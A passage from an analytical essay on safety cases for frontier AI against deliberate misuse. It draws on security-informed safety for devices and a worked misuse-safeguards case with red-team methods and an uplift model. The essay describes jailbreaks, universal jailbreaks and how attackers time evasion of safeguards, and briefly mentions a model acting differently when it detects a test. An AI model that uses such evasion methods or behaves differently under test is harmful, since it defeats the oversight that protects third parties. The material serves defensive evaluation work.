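# Misuse and adversarial users in safety cases for frontier AI

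## Why adversaries strain an argument built for accidents

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. This definition follows a British defence standard reprinted in the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024). Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and other dangerous industries followed. The latest to take it up are developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in use. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for instance, have written safety cases into their policies for managing severe risks. The older industries worried mostly about accidents, but much of the harm that AI developers have to rule out comes from people who intend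 it.

### What a safety case looks like

The reader of a safety case starts from the assumption that the outcome isn't safe enough and judges whether the case shows otherwise, whereas an inspector with a checklist judges whether the maker followed the rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists the four parts of a safety case as objectives, arguments, evidence, and a scope outside which the argument no longer applies.

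Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that the passenger lift in an office block will not fall. (This is a toy example, figures included.)

- **Claim:** with up to eight people aboard and two inspections a year, the chance of the car falling is below one in ten million per year.
- **Argument:** the car falls only if the cable breaks and the emergency brake then fails to grip. These failures have unrelated causes, so their chances multiply. It is enough to show that the cable breaks less than once in 10,000 years and that the brake misses less than once in 1,000 uses.
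- **Evidence:** for the cable, service records from thousands of lifts of the same design; for the brake, 3,000 test drops without a miss. (If the brake really missed one time in 1,000, a clean run of 3,000 would come up only about 5% of the time.)

Engineers call this layout claims, arguments, evidence. A real case has many more levels, because the writer keeps splitting claims until each one rests on something a reviewer can inspect. Writers can easily leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues point to a published sketch of a safety case for frontier AI in which no argument connects the evidence to the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack.

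In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve a safety case before it licenses anybody to build or run a facility, as Buhl and colleagues note. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says in its guide to the offshore regulations of 2005 that running an oil or gas installation without a current case that it has accepted is an offence. That regime dates from the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988, after which a public inquiry put safety cases first among its 106 recommendations. The British Ministry of Defence asks for a case with all the equipment it buys. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from SCSC, a British network of safety engineers, lists standards and guidance for infusion pumps in the United States, for road vehicles and for railway signalling. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, although most practitioners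 believe they are.

A security case is the same kind of argument, made about resistance to deliberate attack. *Security Assurance Cases* (Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato, 2020) explains that vehicle makers now have to write them because the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 requires a case for each vehicle's computing systems. A security case has the same format and diagrams as a safety case, but the writer often splits the top claim differently. The lift manufacturer split it by the ways in which parts fail. A security engineer often splits it by threats, and must then add the assumption that the list of threats is complete. The lift manufacturer makes a similar assumption about its list of failures, but attackers actively search for threats that the security engineer missed.

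Security cases are also newer and less proven than safety cases. Mohamad and colleagues reviewed 51 relevant papers, selected from 8,440 search results, and concluded that the available methods still lacked validation and tool support. Fewer than a quarter of the papers had an author from industry. In a later thesis, *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023), Mohamad cautioned companies against applying their safety practices to security without accounting for the differences. Some engineers instead revise an existing safety case until each claim also holds under deliberate attack, a practice known as security-informed safety.

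### What changes when somebody wants the failure

The lift calculation assumed that the test drops were a fair sample of future use and that the cable and the brake would fail for unrelated reasons. Neither assumption holds if a saboteur disables the brake before attacking the cable. The chance of a fall is then roughly the chance that somebody attempts sabotage, and test drops provide no evidence about that. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) makes the general point that safety engineers rely on several independent barriers, and an attacker puts both the strength and the independence of those barriers in doubt.

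*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference between accidents and adversaries with an example from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a short number computed from the text. If noise on the line garbles the message, the number no longer matches and Bob knows. The checksum does nothing against Eve, who changes the message on purpose and computes a new number to match. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Unlike noise, Eve reacts to the defence, so one that works against noise can be useless against her.

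The same thing happens to failure rates. Take a chatbot that refuses harmful requests 999 times in 1,000 (a toy figure again). If such requests arrived by accident, the chatbot would comply with about one in a thousand, and the developer could decide whether that was acceptable. But a customer who wants the answer can keep trying. Even if every attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, after 1,000 attempts and over 99% after 5,000. Assuming independence understates the risk here, too, because the customer learns something from each refusal. A determined attacker cares about the weakest point, which can be very poor even when the average over all requests is excellent.

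Attackers also share what they find, so failures that looked rare and scattered can happen together. When one person posts a working attack on a chatbot, everyone who reads the post can use it. By contrast, a lift brake failing in one building doesn't make the brakes in other buildings more likely to fail, unless they share a manufacturing fault.

An attacker can also switch between models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares the defences of several developers' models and reports that some hold up well while others give way quickly and cheaply, so a terrorist whom one model stops could try another. A developer's safety case for its own model can do little about this.

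Some attackers also wait, which makes a year without incidents harder to interpret. An engineer can count each quiet year of a lift's service as evidence of safety because the hazard was present all year. For an AI model, a quiet year might mean that the defences held, but it might also mean that no serious attacker had yet taken an interest, or that somebody has a working attack and is saving it for a more capable model. Bloomfield and colleagues add that controls on installed equipment weaken over its lifetime, even if nobody changes them, because attackers and their technology improve.

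The risk of some attacks, like that of accidents, can be estimated from past frequencies. Insurers successfully price burglary and card fraud this way because there are many thieves, the stakes of each theft are small, and one year resembles the next. Misuse of a chatbot for petty fraud may be similar. But there is too little data to do this for rare, catastrophic attacks by a few capable people, which are what frontier AI safety cases are mostly about.

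### The attacker as customer

Engineers often say, as Bloomfield and colleagues do, that safety protects the environment from the system and security protects the system from the environment. A reactor leak is a safety problem, for example, while a hacker in the reactor's control room is a security problem.

Misuse of an AI model fits neither the usual description of an accident nor that of a security breach. The person misusing the model is a paying customer with the same access as everyone else. Nobody has stolen the model, altered it or knocked it offline, so the confidentiality, integrity and availability that security engineers classically protect are intact. The harm falls on people who may never have used the product, as it might in an accident, but an intelligent opponent causes it. Safety methods built for accidents, such as a lift manufacturer's, assume there is no such opponent.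 According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, lone actors have used models to plan mass shootings and bombings, terrorist groups have used them to assist in combat, and states have used them to conduct cyberattacks.

Lin and colleagues place misuse where safety and security overlap. They distinguish the two fields by intent rather than direction, and they count it as a security matter when an attacker gets a language model past its safety filters. That seems right, but the distinction works less well when a customer asks a direct question and gets a useful answer because nobody foresaw the harmful purpose. This is a security failure by intent, but not by their formal definition, which concerns attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations, because the customer attacked none of these. In practice, a developer has to combine the safety engineer's top claim, that people outside will not come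 to harm, with the security engineer's assumption of an opponent.

Safeguards are measures to stop users from getting harmful help from a model. They include training the model to refuse, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) and account bans. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Most jailbreaks work on only some harmful requests, but a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology, so an attacker who has one no longer needs to search for others. To learn how hard jailbreaks are to find, a developer engages a red team, a group of people who attack the system to test its defences.

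Uplift is how much a model raises an attacker's chance of causing harm, compared with other tools. Suppose 1,000 novices would try to build a weapon, and one in 100 would succeed with textbooks and a search engine. A model that raised this rate to three in 100 would provide an uplift of two percentage points, which means 20 more successes. A state laboratory that already succeeds nine times in ten can gain at most ten points. A figure for uplift therefore means little unless the developer names the adversary class, which is a group of attackers with similar skill, money, time and access, such as novices, organised criminals or states.

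### Too weak to help, or guarded well enough

A developer can argue that a model is too weak to give dangerous help, or that its safeguards are strong enough to withhold it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) calls the first an inability argument and the second a control argument, and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. If the robber is an infant, the diamond is safe whatever the locks are like. If the robber is in jail, the diamond is safe as long as the jail holds. The paper also describes a robber who could steal the diamond but doesn't, and a security chief whose word everyone accepts.

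Some safety arguments treat the AI system itself as the adversary. With misuse, the adversary is the user, and the model is a tool he might use. A well-behaved model's refusal to help then becomes one more safeguard against him, and a jailbreak is a way to get past it.

Buhl and colleagues sketch an inability case for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The case must show that the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more stays below one in ten million per year. Experts set red lines, meaning capabilities that would make such an event possible, and the developer runs tests to show that the model does not cross them. Because users will find better ways to prompt the model and connect it to other tools after release, the sketch includes a buffer for one year of such improvements. Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer must write a new case. The evidence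 consists of test results, expert opinion, red-team reports and forecasts. None of this includes a count of attackers, so the developer has to rely on judgement to get from "crosses no red line" to "one in ten million". Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

An inability argument is useful against attackers mainly because it hardly depends on what they do. If a model contains nothing useful about pathogens, a jailbreak gains nothing, and the developer need not estimate how many people will look for one. But the developer must be confident that its testers got the most out of the model, since an attacker may spend longer on it than they did. The argument also stops working once models become capable enough. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, models are starting to cross the high-risk thresholds that developers set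 for themselves, and outside evaluators have confirmed that models are highly capable in biology and cybersecurity. For those models and domains, the inability argument no longer holds or soon won't.

In a safeguards argument, the developer concedes that the model could help with misuse but claims that users will not get that help. If a red team finds no jailbreak in 1,000 hours, that shows only that this team could not find one in that time. The developer must still argue that the adversaries who matter are no more skilled, patient or numerous. Feakins and colleagues object that frontier AI safety cases in general treat a system as safe because its developer could not find problems with it. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because the test planes stayed in the air. The objection is stronger when the concern is attackers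 rather than accidents, because the people looking for problems after release may be better at it than the developer's own testers. Developers can partly answer the objection by splitting the claim about safeguards into a tree of smaller claims and testing each one.

Uplift raises another dispute because it counts only what a model adds over other tools, including rival models. If a rival's safeguards are easy to break, a developer can argue that a flaw in its own adds little danger. That argument is correct for a single company, but if every company makes it, each can point to the others and none has to fix its safeguards.

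Inability arguments can also be hard to separate from arguments that rely on oversight or safeguards. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a trial in which an application developer, RobotCorp, tried to build on a Google DeepMind inability case. That case assumed oversight of the model, so it was arguably a control case, and a customer who acquires the model does not acquire the oversight. Misuse cases can have the same problem. If testers measure what a model can do while its refusals are switched on, a low score may reflect the refusals, and a developer who reports it as inability has made a safeguards argument without testing the safeguards.

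## A device safety case revised for attackers

In 2013 Bloomfield and colleagues went through an ordinary safety case claim by claim and asked what each claim would need if someone might attack the device. The case was for a small computerised device such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. It is only an outline, and a real case would also cover compliance with standards and the law and justify each step more carefully. But the outline is detailed enough to show where attackers change a safety argument and where they don't.

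### The case before attackers

The top claim is that the deployed device delivers its service "OK", which means roughly that it does its job, that people can operate it and that it is safe. The claim splits like this:

- **The device is OK now.**
  - Its configuration is right.
  - Its users have had the right training.
  - The purchased device is OK, because:
    - the device that evaluators examined is OK (it has the safety properties it should, its makers have dealt with hazards and vulnerabilities, and its design is suitable);
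    - the supply chain delivers a device equivalent to the one that evaluators examined.
- **The device will be OK in future.** Either the device or some other system detects and responds to events such as component failures and changes in the surroundings.

The safety case includes the claim about equivalence because evaluators examine an example of the device, not every unit a hospital buys. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this claim can be hard to support when the manufacturer makes "small" changes to a digital product.

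### What attackers add

Safety engineers often leave their assumptions about a device's surroundings implicit. To account for attackers, the case needs an explicit threat model that specifies who the attackers are, what resources they have, and which protections outside the device, such as a locked ward or a hospital firewall, the argument relies on. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest an explicit claim about resilience, the ability to adapt and recover when something unforeseen gets through.

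The next addition is confidentiality. An ordinary safety case already covers integrity and availability, since a pump that delivers the wrong dose or stops pumping is unsafe whatever the cause, but it has less reason to address who can read the device's data. An attacker might steal valuable information, such as a control algorithm, or use product details to plan a later attack. The revised case therefore claims that the device protects valuable information and does not leak anything that unacceptably raises the risk of a successful attack. It also claims that the deployed service "does not facilitate attacks on itself or others". For example, a hacked pump could deliver every dose correctly and still give an intruder a way into the rest of the hospital's network.

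The claim about the future has to cover malicious events as well as benign ones, and the threats will change while the device is in service. In 2019 slides on lessons from railway signalling, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a "living" safety case, which engineers update as threats change and controls weaken.

Some claims keep their wording but need more detailed support. To show that the configuration is right, the manufacturer may now need independent checks on settings and tighter control of access to the tools that change them. Training has to include security awareness. The claim that the supply chain delivers an equivalent device is also unchanged, but it matters much more because an attacker may try to swap or alter a unit on its way to the customer.

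The claims about the evaluated device change most. They must now cover security properties as well as safety properties. Each security control is also a new function that might interfere with an existing one, so engineers must do more testing to show that a failure in one part cannot disable a critical function elsewhere. The claim about vulnerabilities used to concern the product, but now it must also cover each stage of the device's life and each organisation that handles it. For example, safety standards already require engineers to justify trusting software tools, but the concern used to be honest mistakes. An attacker could make a tool insert malicious code or fail to report a flaw it found.

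The paper matches its claims to entries in an American government catalogue of security controls. Under the configuration claim, it lists separation of duties (no one can complete a sensitive change alone) and least privilege (each account has only the access it needs). This shows where evidence might come from, but a control's presence in the catalogue does not show that it would stop the attackers in the threat model.

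### Same hazards, different likelihoods

Bloomfield and colleagues say that considering attackers leaves the hazards the same but may change judgements about how likely a hazard is to lead to an accident. A software fault or a saboteur can make an infusion pump give an overdose, but the saboteur can silence the alarm first, just as the saboteur in the lift example disabled the brake.

Something like this happened at a Middle Eastern petrochemical plant, where investigators found malware known as Triton in late 2017. According to the 2019 slides, attackers had tampered with both the process controls and the safety system meant to protect the plant if those controls failed. They had been inside the plant's systems for more than two years. An attacker may find it quite easy to arrange a coincidence that would not be credible as an accident, so the *Code of Practice Cyber Security and Safety*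 (2020) tells engineers not to dismiss a risk because they can't think of a credible cause. The IET, Britain's main professional body for electrical engineers, produced the code with the National Cyber Security Centre.

The 2013 paper doesn't strictly follow the rule that hazards stay the same, since one of its tables lists leaks of confidential information as "new hazards". The rule seems right for the physical harms that a device can do, which depend on what it is connected to, but less so for harms that exist only because somebody wants something.

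### Why ALARP is hard to show

British law requires companies to reduce health and safety risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and regulators check whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. A company has to weigh the risk against the trouble, time and money needed to control it. Some safety laws let it stop only when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Bloomfield and colleagues predict that demonstrating ALARP for security risks "will be problematical", but they give little reason beyond noting that safety and security requirements will compete. Encryption, for instance, protects a command to a pump from tampering but also delays it and adds a component that can fail.

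IET gives more reasons. Nobody had published guidance on how to show that protection against cyberattack meets the test. Security managers usually work to a risk appetite, the level of risk the owner will accept, and have no obligation to go below it. Threats and vulnerabilities also change quickly, and many are unknown.

The missing likelihoods are the most serious problem. Suppose a control costs £1 million and would prevent an attack that kills ten people. If the chance of that attack over the device's lifetime is one in ten, the control saves one life on average, at £1 million. If the chance is one in 10,000, it costs £1 billion per life saved. The manufacturer should clearly buy the control in the first case and could probably refuse in the second, but it cannot tell from records of past attacks which case it is in.

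IET suggests using the difficulty of a successful attack as a stand-in for its likelihood, but warns that difficulty can fall quickly. Where the uncertainty is very large, it suggests basing precautions only on the severity of the harm. This advice is workable, but a company that follows it is no longer comparing costs with expected benefits, which was the point of ALARP.

### Within and beyond the design basis

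A design basis threat is a set of attacker capabilities that a system is formally required to withstand. Bloomfield and colleagues separate resilience to threats within the design basis from resilience to everything beyond it, including threats that the designers knew of but ignored or considered not credible, and threats that nobody thought of. Traditional safety methods deal with events within the design basis, often successfully. Engineers can't test against a list of threats beyond it, so claims about resilience to them have to be about noticing that something is wrong, limiting the damage and recovering.

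Recovery matters partly because engineers design many train and power plant systems to stop when they detect a fault. A stopped train rarely crashes, but as Bloomfield and colleagues pointed out in 2016, an attacker can deny people the service relatively easily by triggering the stop. Stopping is also unsafe for some devices, since a patient who depends on a continuous drug may come to harm when the pump shuts down.

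### The same method on a nuclear site

In 2017 Bloomfield and colleagues applied this thinking to smart devices in nuclear plants, such as radiation monitors, relays and turbine governors. These contain a microprocessor, but the people who use them cannot reprogram them. The 2013 outline called for a threat model without supplying one, and the later paper gives an example scale of what an attacker would need to be able to do:

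| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| A | Has no access to the system; may run attack programs that others wrote |
| B | Has physical access, such as an engineer who plugs in a console without authorisation, or somebody whose infected laptop does the damage unknowingly |
| C | Knows basic security engineering, uses standard tools and public information, and can influence insiders with routine skills |
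| D | Is an expert with equipment to practise on, proprietary information and influence over knowledgeable insiders |
| E | Is an expert who builds new tools and large test beds, times several attacks together and can influence expert insiders |

The paper expects government agencies to advise on which levels a given plant should plan for, because they have the intelligence on real attackers. Whoever writes a safety case for a nuclear device would therefore have to rely on a judgement they cannot fully check.

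The paper also makes the supply-chain claim much more concrete. A plant could buy devices anonymously or at random, so that suppliers do not know which units are going to a nuclear site. Assessors could examine the units the plant will actually install, though they would need cheaper methods to do this repeatedly. Digital signatures on the code would make tampering easier to spot.

A bigger problem is that a device's security can weaken over time. Engineers use cryptographic hashes to detect altered files, but these weaken as researchers find ways to attack them, and a nuclear device may have a design life of decades. Security engineers therefore hold that a system's security should not depend on anything they cannot easily change. But patching a device inside a plant is difficult, and each patch carries some safety risk, so safety engineers want to consider a change carefully even when security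 engineers want to fix a known hole immediately. The paper offers only partial remedies, such as installing a mixture of device types and staging the maintenance.

Finally, somebody may have tampered with the evidence or held back bad findings. The authors want an explicit claim that the evidence is trustworthy, split if necessary into one claim for each organisation that supplied evidence. They do not say where checking the evidence should stop, and a note in the 2019 slides concedes that "evidence about evidence could get horribly recursive".

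### One argument or two

The 2013 method ends with a single tree that contains both safety and security claims. The stated reasons are practical. A company doesn't want to pay twice for assurance, and it especially doesn't want to discover late in a project that a security measure conflicts with a safety requirement, which could force a redesign.

IET describes a conflict of this kind from aviation. Having two pilots protects passengers if one becomes incapacitated. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, aircraft got cockpit doors that intruders could not force. In 2015 a suicidal co-pilot locked the captain out and flew an Airbus into the ground. The door worked as a security measure but defeated the safety measure of having a second pilot.

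The 2017 paper sketches how one policy might handle such conflicts. When the threat is high, security restrictions can take priority if the safety analysis shows that the plant can tolerate them. In a plant emergency, security rules may give way if other measures compensate. For an emergency during a high threat, the paper offers only the possibility of a manual override and calls this a very uncertain area.

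Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, argue against merging safety and security assurance. They observe that no unified method had been widely adopted, and attribute this to how engineers work. Safety and security teams sit in different places and have different skills, and the security team is usually too small to attend every safety meeting. Methods that bring the teams together tend to rely on everyone being competent in both subjects. A single measure of risk would also lose information about uncertainty, which is large for attacks and often smaller for component failures.

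Instead, Johnson and Kelly propose two arguments with the same structure, one for safety and one for security. They restate a set of software safety principles for security, so that a requirement to deal with hazardous behaviour, for example, becomes a requirement to deal with vulnerabilities. Each team builds its own argument at its own pace, and the teams exchange information at agreed synchronisation points. Links connect particular items in the two arguments, so that when the security team revises its record of a vulnerability, the hazards that depend on it are flagged for revision too. The 2019 paper describes this framework and the results Johnson and Kelly hoped for, but does not include a trial on a real system.

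Both camps agree that a safety case which ignores security is worth little, so the dispute is mostly about upkeep. Johnson and Kelly note that several major security patches can come out in less time than it takes to analyse a system once. If the two arguments are separate, the security team can respond to each patch and disturb the safety argument only when a link requires it. The weakness is that somebody has to have thought of the link. An engineer who assessed the cockpit door purely as a barrier against hijackers would have had no obvious reason to connect it to the mental health of pilots. IET's code lands somewhere in between: it keeps the disciplines separate but coordinated, and recommends an explicit assurance case that covers both. (Some industries separate the regulators as well.)

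In March 2025 the SCSC's Security Informed Safety Working Group published guidance on the linked approach, *Security Informed Safety* (2025). It extends the IET's technical principles, uses Johnson and Kelly's framework to structure a joint case, and concentrates on aligning the safety and security teams' work over a system's life. By the summer of 2025 the group was still writing its guidance on evaluating risk, including how to trade a safety risk against a security risk, a difficulty Bloomfield and colleagues had raised twelve years earlier. That November a British government notice, *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025), reported that there were still no model tools or practices for combining safety and human-factors work with the government's approach to building in security.

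### From a device to a chatbot

Much of the device case also fits a chatbot. The developer's red team tests one version of the model behind one set of safeguards, but customers may get a slightly different version a month later, so the developer also has to claim that the deployed system is equivalent to the evaluated one. Small changes cause the same difficulty here as they do for devices. A classifier that the developer retrains to flag fewer honest users may also miss attacks that the old one caught.

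The claim about future threats also applies to a chatbot, and the developer has an easier job here than the owner of a nuclear sensor. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can replace a broken safeguard for every customer at once. It can't do this if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because people will already have copies. Stopping is also easier, because someone who wants help with a weapon gains nothing when the chatbot refuses or the developer closes their account, though honest users lose out if this happens to them.

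The worry about evidence also carries over. A red-team member who finds a jailbreak could keep it secret to sell, and the developer would then count the lack of a report as evidence that the safeguards work. For ALARP, likelihood is as hard to estimate for chatbots as for pumps, but red teams can at least measure how hard a safeguard is to break, which IET recommends as a substitute.

The analogy fails for users. Johnson and Kelly list the assumption of a benevolent operator among the differences between safety and security thinking. The device case relies on that assumption, because the nurse who operates the pump is part of the defence and training makes her better at it. The 2017 scale does allow for bad or careless insiders, but even its rogue engineer has to plug in a console that he has no authority to use. A chatbot's attacker is a user, and security training could at most help him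 avoid detection. He also doesn't fit the scale, which starts with people who lack access. An unskilled customer with a jailbreak that somebody else posted has the skills of level A and all the access he needs.

The 2013 method starts with a safety case for benign conditions and then adjusts the likelihoods to account for attackers. That starting point is also missing for chatbot misuse. The hazard of a user getting help with a weapon would not exist if every user were benign, so an analysis of benign use would not list it. The developer has to build the list of hazards from what attackers might want, and for a general-purpose model that list is long and probably incomplete.

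The top claim has a similar problem. Someone who attacks a pump makes it do its job badly, but someone who misuses a chatbot wants accurate and complete answers, so "delivers its service OK" can stay true throughout the attack. The developer instead needs to claim that the service does not facilitate attacks on others. Bloomfield and colleagues had in mind a compromised device that an attacker turns against other systems. They list this among the areas that need more scrutiny but do not develop it, which is reasonable for a pump. In a misuse case for a chatbot, it becomes the top claim, and the developer has to work out which sub-claims would support it.

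## A worked safety case for misuse safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out a set of such sub-claims for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could, without safeguards, give meaningful help to somebody planning large-scale harm. The developer has to show that its safeguards keep the risk below a stated level, because it cannot argue that the model is too weak to help. The writers came from Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation), MIT, the research programme MATS and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models.

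### Five steps and a missing threshold

The case follows a process that the institute had already recommended to developers. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) has five steps:

1. **State the requirements.** The developer says what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes. A rule that forbids customers to mount cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards stop them.
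2. **Describe the safeguards.** Some stop people with access from getting harmful help, some keep attackers from getting access at all, and some keep the others effective over time.
3. **Gather evidence.** This can include red-team results, tests on existing sets of harmful requests and automated attacks. Outsiders should collect some of the evidence or review it.
4. **Plan regular reassessment**, since new jailbreaks will appear.
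5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough.** The developer writes down its justification, shows it to outsiders for criticism and, ideally, publishes a redacted version.

A developer could follow all five steps and still not know what counts as enough. For example, it might not know whether a model is safe to release if a red team needs 40 hours to find a jailbreak. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) frames the problem as deciding what to measure and what threshold to set for a given level of risk. In its example case, the developer measures how much time an attacker loses to the safeguards, converts that time into expected harm per year, and compares the harm with a threshold T, which could be a number of deaths or a sum of money.

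Developers' actual policies may not give a value for T. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed a policy that uses ASL-3, Anthropic's name for a level of stricter protections, and found no quantitative thresholds for safeguards. Under the policy, red-teaming should show that attackers are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" seriously dangerous information. The example case can't start until someone turns "highly unlikely" into a number.

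### The claim tree

The adversary class is novices. A novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and an attempt counts only if he spends more than two weeks on it. Clymer and colleagues call the type of harm X and the route to it Y so that others can reuse the argument, although some of their evidence mentions pathogens. The tree, with the evidence in brackets, is as follows:

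- **The assistant does not raise the risk of X above T.**
  - **Only route Y matters.** The assistant cannot push the risk above T in any other way than by helping novices along Y. (Experts' assessment of tests for dangerous capabilities.)
  - **Risk through Y stays below T** while the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its policies.
    - The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within one month of identifying the problem. (Its written policies.)
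    - Its tests give a cautious estimate of the risk one month ahead.
      - The main red-team test is cautious.
        - The test requests represent what novices would ask. (Expert assessment.)
        - The safeguards under test are a cautious stand-in for those in service. (The only difference is how often the developer patches.)
        - Red-team members are on average more competent than novices, have at least the same resources and are trying hard. (How the developer hires, equips and pays them.)
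        - The model behaves in tests as it does in service. (Arguments that sabotage by the model, or by somebody who tampered with its training data, is implausible.)
      - The estimate of the time that account bans cost an attacker is cautious. (A separate red team, adjusted by experts.)
      - The uplift model does not understate the current risk. (Expert assessment.)
      - The uplift model also covers the worst case, in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. (Expert assessment.)
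    - The estimate for one month ahead is below T. (The result of the calculation.)
  - **The safeguards stay in place, or improve, for as long as the assistant is in service.** (The developer's commitments, and a judgement that nobody outside seems both motivated and able to remove them.)

Two of these claims serve the same purpose as the supply-chain claim in the infusion-pump case, that the delivered unit matches the one evaluators examined. Here the safeguards must match those evaluated, and so must the model's behaviour, because a model might act differently when it detects a test. The evidence for matching behaviour includes an inability argument, that the assistant could not cause large-scale harm on its own. The AI Security Institute expects most safeguards arguments to need an inability argument. This one will get harder to make as models improve, so a developer cannot simply copy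 this branch from one model's case to the next.

### Putting a time on evasion

The imaginary developer has six safeguards. It trains the assistant to refuse, and it checks customers' identities so that a banned customer cannot easily open a new account. Classifiers block harmful requests and answers. Customers who keep making suspicious requests get a suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and the developer reports the worst cases to the police. It pays people who report jailbreaks, and it buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. It also retrains the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found.

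To test the safeguards, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of route Y. They keep the set from the team that builds the safeguards, which might otherwise tune them to the test. Red-team members then try to get answers to the requests, in any order and wording they like. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as good as the assistant would give without safeguards. This gives a curve for each member that shows how many requests they got through for a given amount of time spent on evasion.

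A red team that wants the model released, or that gets bored, would make the safeguards look better than they are. The developer therefore pays contractors a wage plus a bonus for getting past the safeguards, drops those who do much worse than their colleagues, and doesn't hire anyone who owns shares in the company. It also runs a public competition that pays only for successful attacks. Contractors and competition entrants may use anything a novice could use, including other AI models, a cash budget, and jailbreaks that others have posted or are selling.

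The red-team test has to account for daily patching. A novice who finds a universal jailbreak can use only a few answers before he has to stop and act on them, and by then the developer may have patched it. A red-team member doesn't have to act on the answers, so he could put the whole set of requests through the same jailbreak in an afternoon. During the test, the developer therefore also patches after every third successful request, because the experts think a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day.

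Account bans get an evaluation of their own. If the developer really banned red-team members, they would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would be erratic. Instead, it tells them when they would have lost the account and adds time to their score. A second red team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks. Because some ways round the checks are illegal, experts estimate how much they would help. Suppose a member spends 4 days on jailbreaks and would have lost two accounts on the way. If a replacement account takes 3 days to get, the score is 10 days. (These figures are invented.)

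### From lost time to expected harm

The developer now knows roughly how much time the safeguards cost an attacker, and the uplift model converts this into harm. It uses these quantities:

- a is the number of attempts per year, and D is the average damage if one succeeds.
- f(t) describes how long novices persist: the probability density of spending time t on an attempt.
- p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. It has three versions: p_none with no assistant, p_pre with an unguarded one and p_post with a guarded one.
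- Q is the number of harmful requests per day that a novice makes to an unguarded assistant.
- E(r) is the total time he needs to get r requests past the safeguards, which the red team measured.

The uplift U is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk without any:

```
U = R(post) − R(none)
R(post) = a · D · ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt
R(none) = a · D · ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt
p_post( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_pre( r/Q )
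```

The last line connects the red team's result to the risk. A novice with an unguarded assistant needs r/Q days to make r requests and act on the answers. With safeguards, the novice needs E(r) more days to get equally far.

In an invented example, novices make 10 attempts a year and spend 63 days on each, on average. Every day of effort adds 0.005 percentage points to the chance of success without AI, and 0.02 points with a model without safeguards. Each novice makes 2 requests a day.

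Without AI, an average attempt has a 0.315% chance of success, so the 10 attempts produce 0.0315 expected successes a year. With the unguarded model they produce 0.126, an uplift of 0.0945. Now suppose getting each request past the safeguards takes an extra day. A request that used to take half a day now takes a day and a half, so the novice spends 42 of his 63 days on evasion and only 21 on the weapon. The uplift falls to 0.0105.

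| Evasion time per request | Days left for the weapon | Expected successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 63 | 0.0315 | n/a |
| None (unguarded model) | 63 | 0.126 | 0.0945 |
| A quarter of a day | 42 | 0.084 | 0.0525 |
| One day | 21 | 0.042 | 0.0105 |

If a success would kill 1,000 people on average, the uplift in the last row means about 10 expected deaths a year, and the uplift in the row above it means about 50. If T is 20 deaths, the developer could release the model at 10 expected deaths but not at 50.

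In this example, only the total time the novice loses matters. A universal jailbreak that takes 21 days to find and then adds no delay is as useful to him as one that takes a quarter of a day per request over 84 requests. If someone else finds and posts the universal jailbreak, he loses almost no time.

The model relies on six assumptions: a novice needs at least two weeks to succeed; the number of attempts per year is fixed; attempts are independent; the assistant affects risk only by saving time; a novice asks a guarded assistant the same questions in the same order as he would ask an unguarded one; and he wants a fixed number of answers per day. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of these are false but say that all of them can be made conservative, so that the errors overstate the risk.

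The assumption about asking the same questions is not conservative as it stands. A sensible novice would use a jailbreak only for the answers that save him the most time. In the example, an unguarded request saves 1.5 days on average. Suppose that half of the requests save 3 days and the other half save nothing. If evasion takes a day, he will skip the useless half, and the uplift is 0.0315, three times the model's estimate. The developer could correct for this by testing the most valuable requests separately, but it would have to know which ones they are.

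### One month to respond

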